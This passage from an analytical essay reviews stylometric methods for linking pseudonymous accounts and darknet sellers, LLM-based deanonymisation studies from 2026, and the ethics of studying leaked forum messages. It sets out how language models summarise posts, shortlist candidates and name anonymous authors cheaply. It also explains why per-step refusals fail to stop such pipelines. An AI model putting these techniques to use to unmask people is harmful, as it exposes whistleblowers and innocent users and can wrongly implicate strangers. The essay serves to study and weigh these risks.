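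The main test used 50 *Guardian* accounts, each split into two halves of about 15,000 characters, roughly two-thirds of what the original Doppelgänger Finder needed. The program tested scored 99.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. With 300 halves, it scored 96.8%. Both scores are for matching halves of split accounts rather than real second accounts.

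Pennekamp and colleagues' results are much less informative when few authors have a second account, because the scoring rule gives full credit for every account that has no partner and that the program does not flag. In a test with 100 accounts and one true pair, a program that flagged nothing would score about 99.6%. The real program scored between 97.4% and 99.5% in the tests with one pair. Pennekamp and colleagues acknowledge that missed pairs hardly lower the score here.

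When the researchers tried the program on real accounts, one pair it flagged scored 0.44, far above the threshold of 0.012. Both accounts posted in English on a German site, and the researchers strongly believed they belonged to different people. The program had apparently matched them because they used the same language. The researchers could not confirm any of the other pairs, and they did not report running the unmodified Doppelgänger Finder on the same comments.

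In *Photo-based Vendor Re-identification on Darknet Marketplaces using Deep Neural Networks*, Wang (2018) found a similar problem with copied text. Darknet markets are trading sites that users reach through Tor, a network that hides their location. Sellers there often photograph their own goods, and Wang trained neural networks to recognise each seller's photographs. For comparison, he built a stylometric classifier similar to that of Afroz and colleagues and ran it on product descriptions. He split each seller's material in two and tested how well each method matched the halves.

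The stylometric classifier was right 94% to 99% of the time before Wang removed repeated sentences, and 58% to 85% of the time afterwards, depending on the market and the amount of text. The earlier scores were high largely because sellers pasted the same sentences into many listings. Matching sellers by their photographs was 87% to 93% accurate after he removed duplicate images, in tests requiring at least 20 photographs per seller. The photographs also covered several times as many sellers as the text did.

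Wang's test is the closest to a direct comparison between Doppelgänger Finder and a later method on criminal markets, but it reproduced only part of Doppelgänger Finder. Wang used the same kind of features and classifier, but left out the step of removing each account in turn and combining the scores from both directions. Product descriptions are also poor material for stylometry, and the median description on one market, Agora, was only 118 words long. His results are a good reason to prefer photographs for linking sellers on such markets, but they don't show how the two methods would compare on long private messages.

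### Criminal markets since 2018

Later researchers have mostly tried to use less text. In *Using stylometry to track cybercriminals in darknet forums*, Ekambaranathan (2018) linked the accounts of users who moved elsewhere after a market closed. His method was 98.7% accurate on 1,000 Twitter users and needed at least 25 posts per person.

Maneriker, He and Parthasarathy (2021), in *SYSML*, worked with groups of up to five posts from four darknet forums. Their neural network uses the day of the week and the part of the forum where a post appeared, as well as its words. Given five posts by one user, it ranked another group by that user among its ten best matches 36% to 64% of the time. It did much better than the two earlier neural networks they compared it with, but they did not compare it with Doppelgänger Finder.

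Those figures measure whether the program can recognise posts by the same username, because the researchers had no list of people with several accounts. They matched 33 pairs of accounts across markets by their PGP keys (codes for encrypting messages) and a check by hand, but used these to train the network. They then checked its four strongest new matches between markets and confirmed all of them. Three had the same username on both markets, so a search for usernames would have found them too. Some of the most recognisable users were newcomers whose posts showed little personal style, such as "26, 27, 28", written to reach the number of posts that their forum required.

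Results like these are hard to compare because nearly every team has used its own data and its own test. In *VeriDark*, Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2022) made this complaint about cybercrime research and published a large shared collection of texts from darknet forums and related Reddit communities. This at least lets researchers test different programs on the same writing.

By 2026 researchers were using transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena (2026) trained transformers on advertisements from seven darknet markets. The models outperformed traditional stylometric methods at identifying known sellers, and did well at linking advertisements by sellers who weren't in the training data. He extended the approach to escort advertisements, hoping to help police find trafficking networks,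 and combined text with photographs. The remaining problems he lists include the need for labelled data and changes in criminals' behaviour.

The labels are still indirect. For the escort advertisements, Saxena treated a shared phone number as the sign of a shared seller, much as Afroz and colleagues used a shared email address. A seller who used a different number for each identity would count as several people, and a program that correctly linked those identities would be scored as wrong. Newer models are very probably better than the 2014 methods on short advertisements. It is harder to say whether they are better on long private messages, because none of these later studies compared its models with Doppelgänger Finder on such messages.

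## What does it mean for anonymity, and was it right to use the leaked messages?

Doppelgänger Finder can link a whistleblower's accounts as well as a fraudster's, because the method does not depend on what the writer has done. Afroz and colleagues developed it on ordinary blogs and note that it can also find multiple identities on harmless sites.

The program links pseudonyms but does not by itself identify the person behind them. Its match for pair 8 showed that two accounts had one owner, but not who he was. The danger is that someone can combine what linked accounts reveal. A person may post carefully under one name and mention his employer or home town under another. If one of the accounts uses a real name, as many blogs do, linking it to a pseudonym identifies the person behind the pseudonym.

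An employer looking for the source of a leak already has a list of staff and years of their emails, so it could probably use ordinary authorship attribution instead of Doppelgänger Finder. But ordinary attribution picks the most likely person on the list even if the real author isn't on it, so an innocent employee could be blamed.

### Disguise and Anonymouth

Afroz and her co-authors presented the method mainly as a way to fight crime, since it could recognise known criminals after they changed identities. They add in the paper's final sentence that the work shows the need for better privacy tools, such as Anonymouth, for writers who don't want anyone to link their pseudonyms. Anonymouth analyses a draft much as its companion program JStylo does, then suggests changes that would mask the author's writing habits.

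Greenstadt had explained the purpose of the two programs in Drexel University's *Engineers release authorship software*, saying that people who report on human rights, blow the whistle or voice unpopular opinions need to know "whether stylometry may reveal their identity". This is a reasonable defence of research into attacks on anonymity, but Doppelgänger Finder is much easier to use for an attack than Anonymouth is for protection. Doppelgänger Finder can process a whole forum in one run, while Anonymouth requires each writer to revise each text. The researchers also published Doppelgänger Finder's code, so forum administrators could use it too.

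Afroz and colleagues describe two ways to escape the program, one of which is to abandon each account before it contains enough text. They argue that a criminal who did this would lose his standing, because forums reward long posting histories. That is a fair answer for established sellers, although Allodi, Corradin and Massacci found that many Carders members got round the posting rules. It doesn't apply to whistleblowers. Someone who sends one letter to a newspaper doesn't need a long posting history and will never write enough for the program to work.

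The other way is to change one's style, which they call difficult but possible. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) had reported in *Adversarial Stylometry* that deliberate disguise had a "devastating effect" on existing methods. The 2014 team saw no evidence of forum members doing this, but they mostly studied accounts that the program had linked, which would not include those of a member who disguised his second account well.

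### What language models can do with less text

Large language models have made a short posting history much less of a protection, partly because they use what people write about as well as how they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched accounts in four steps:

1. A model reads a person's posts and summarises the identifying details, such as job and interests.
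2. The program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. A model picks the best match from this shortlist, or declines to choose.
4. The program ranks the matches by confidence, so that the attacker can keep only the safest ones.

In one test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts and tried to match them to the profiles again. At 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the proposed matches were correct, they found 68% of the true matches with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% with about 89,000. With an older method, the figure was 0.1%.

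The older method adapted an attack that identified Netflix customers by their film ratings. Here it compared 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and ignored writing style, so the gap between the two methods doesn't show how Doppelgänger Finder would have done. The new method also relies mainly on content, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and a summary of someone's posts will keep few traces of habits such as comma use.

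Their closest test to account linking used split Reddit accounts rather than real second accounts. They divided the comments of each of 5,000 users into an earlier and a later set, with a year's gap, and tried to match the sets among 10,000 candidates. The full method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. They estimated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, simpler versions would still find about 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision.

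They also gave an AI agent web access and asked it to name 338 Hacker News users from edited profiles. It named 226 correctly, for $1 to $4 per profile. They think the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is in the cost.

Besides lowering the cost of identifying authors, language models may do it more accurately than people. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models picked a paper's author from a few candidates 42% of the time, while human researchers did so 11% of the time under the same conditions.

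In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates, web access or other samples of the author's writing. The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer 55% of the time, or 50% if the name had to match exactly.

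The model's success depended on how much information it had about the author. The researchers had it rate its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3. It identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it found the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with no posts there in that time.

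It is harder to tell how much the model relied on style. In a separate set of 1,559 public reviews, it identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, on 34 recent papers about language technology. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers from topic keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Style may explain some of the increase between the abstract and the full text, but the full text also contains more facts.

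Neither study repeats the task that Doppelgänger Finder performs.

| Study | What the method receives | What it returns | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afroz and colleagues | A collection of accounts with at least 4,500 words each | Pairs of accounts | Writing habits, and some content |
| Lermen and colleagues | Two sets of profiles, or one profile and the web | A matching account or a name | Personal details in the posts |
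| Desai and colleagues | One text | A name or username | Earlier exposure to the author |

Doppelgänger Finder might link two Carders accounts whose owner has written nothing else online, while Fable 5.2 would probably be unable to name the owner of either. Fable 5.2 has the advantage when the owner of two pseudonymous accounts is a prolific blogger. If it gives the same name for a text from each account, it has also linked the accounts, and it needs far less text than Doppelgänger Finder to do so.

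### Does AI writing hide the author?

Letting a language model do the writing seems to hide the author. An AI-text detector classed 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and the models that Desai and colleagues tested could name the reviewer for only 1–4% of these. Some of those reviewers may also have been less familiar to the models, so AI writing may not be the only reason for the low rate.

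Desai and her co-authors cite several 2026 studies that found AI writing becoming more uniform. It still varies enough by developer that Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text generated by an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI model. People who use an assistant therefore probably replace some of their own writing habits with ones they share with its other users.

Doppelgänger Finder might therefore miss a pair of accounts if the owner used an assistant for only one of them. It might also match two strangers because they were the only members using a particular assistant, much as the extended program matched two people who posted in English on a German site. None of these studies tested either possibility.

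Using AI to rewrite one's own text protects anonymity less than having AI write the text from the start. Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make texts harder to attribute while keeping their meaning, then compared how often models identified the author before and after the rewriting.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews from six volunteers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | About 41% | About 15% |
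| Public reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | About 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Rewriting made the private reviews much harder to attribute, which suggests that their wording had revealed a lot about who wrote them, although the rewriting may also have removed some revealing details. Papers remained almost as easy to attribute, probably because rewording doesn't change their subject matter. Anonymouth would have the same limitation, since changing sentence lengths doesn't hide what someone works on.

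Other defences look weak. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what models have already learned from them. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused the task more often than the other models, but still for fewer than 2% of texts. Developers could make their models refuse more often. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 through the programming interface. But Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals because each step of their attack looks like harmless summarising or searching.

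The models can also imitate people. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a Reddit community and asked for two comments in that person's style. For 74 of 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it could already identify, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target. The imitations might not have fooled human readers. Even so, a match in style is weaker evidence than it was in 2014, because someone else may have imitated the style.

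### The leaked messages

The 2014 paper has no ethics section. It doesn't mention a review board, the university committee that assesses risks to people before research begins, though one may have approved the study. To protect the members, Afroz and colleagues printed only the first three letters of each username. This does little to hide them from anyone who has the leaked database, especially since the paper also quotes one private message word for word, and a text search would find its sender.

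In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) assess two other studies of leaked forums, one co-written by McCoy in 2011 and one by Afroz and McCoy in 2017. They found that neither study had an ethics section or mentioned board approval. They also cover the main arguments for using such data, but they don't assess Doppelgänger Finder.

Anyone could already download the databases, so one argument is that studying them exposed nothing new. Thomas and colleagues accept that research may do no additional harm if it identifies nobody and the researchers store the data securely. But they also warn that a new technique can do new harm with public data, and give deanonymisation as an example. Doppelgänger Finder is such a technique. For instance, the leak contained the messages of both accounts in pair 8, but discovering that they had one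 owner took further work.

Asking the members for consent was impractical, since they were anonymous and many were committing crimes. The Menlo Report, a 2012 US guide to ethics in computing research, recommends that a review board protect people's interests when they can't give consent, so this difficulty was a reason to consult a board.

Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues note in *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (2024) that many forum researchers rely on guidance from the British Society of Criminology. The guidance permits research without consent on publicly available communities if the subject is collective behaviour and the aim isn't to identify individuals. Public forum posts may well qualify, but private messages don't. Linking accounts also means studying individuals, even when nobody learns their names.

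Research on these forums benefits the public by showing how markets for stolen data work, which can help prevent fraud. It is less clear whether the research needed private messages. The messages made attribution more accurate and helped confirm which pairs of accounts shared an author, but many Carders members had also written enough public posts for the analysis, so the researchers could have tried linking accounts with those first.

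Thomas and colleagues describe two researchers who faced a similar choice after hackers leaked the database of Patreon, a crowdfunding site. The researchers decided not to use it, partly because they could collect what they needed from the public website without seeing anyone's private messages.

According to Hughes and colleagues, leaked forum messages can include fraud victims' details and the personal conversations of law-abiding members. Doppelgänger Finder's product filter discarded many listings of stolen data, but the researchers still read private messages by hand.

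Members could face arrest or violence. If a correct link helps to convict a fraudster, his victims would reasonably count that as a benefit. But a published link could also lead to violence if a cheated trading partner used it to work out whom to look for. Thomas and colleagues cite the killings of suspected drug dealers and users in the Philippines in 2016 as a reason for care with data from drug markets. A wrong link, like several the program made on Carders, is worse because a stranger could suffer for someone else's fraud.

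Using the messages was probably defensible, since the databases were already circulating and the researchers named nobody. Their reporting is harder to defend, because they could have left out the partial usernames and the quotation without weakening any result. A short account of how they stored the data would also have helped readers judge the risk.

These omissions were common in the field. Hughes and colleagues reviewed 99 studies of cybercrime communities, including the 2014 paper, and found that 82.8% mentioned neither approval by a review board nor an exemption. Eleven had approval and six were exempt. The review, which Afroz co-wrote, recommends that all such research set out its ethical case, and it lists withholding usernames among the precautions researchers take. Afroz has therefore since supported a stricter standard than the 2014 paper met.

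Both of the 2026 studies that tested language models on online accounts had board approval and discussed the ethics at length. On Desai and colleagues' team, only Hal Daumé III, who had helped run the 2020 conference, handled its confidential reviews. The companies running the models received the text without the reviewers' names. Lermen and colleagues avoided unmasking genuinely pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit, but they identified some scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. Unlike the 2014 team, they withheld their code.

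Neither study used hacked data, so their boards didn't have to decide whether using stolen messages was acceptable. Forum researchers can now often avoid that question too, because the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares more than 100 million posts from 34 forums under a legal agreement meant to prevent misuse. Its software can't collect private messages, so anyone repeating the 2014 study with this data could use only public posts.
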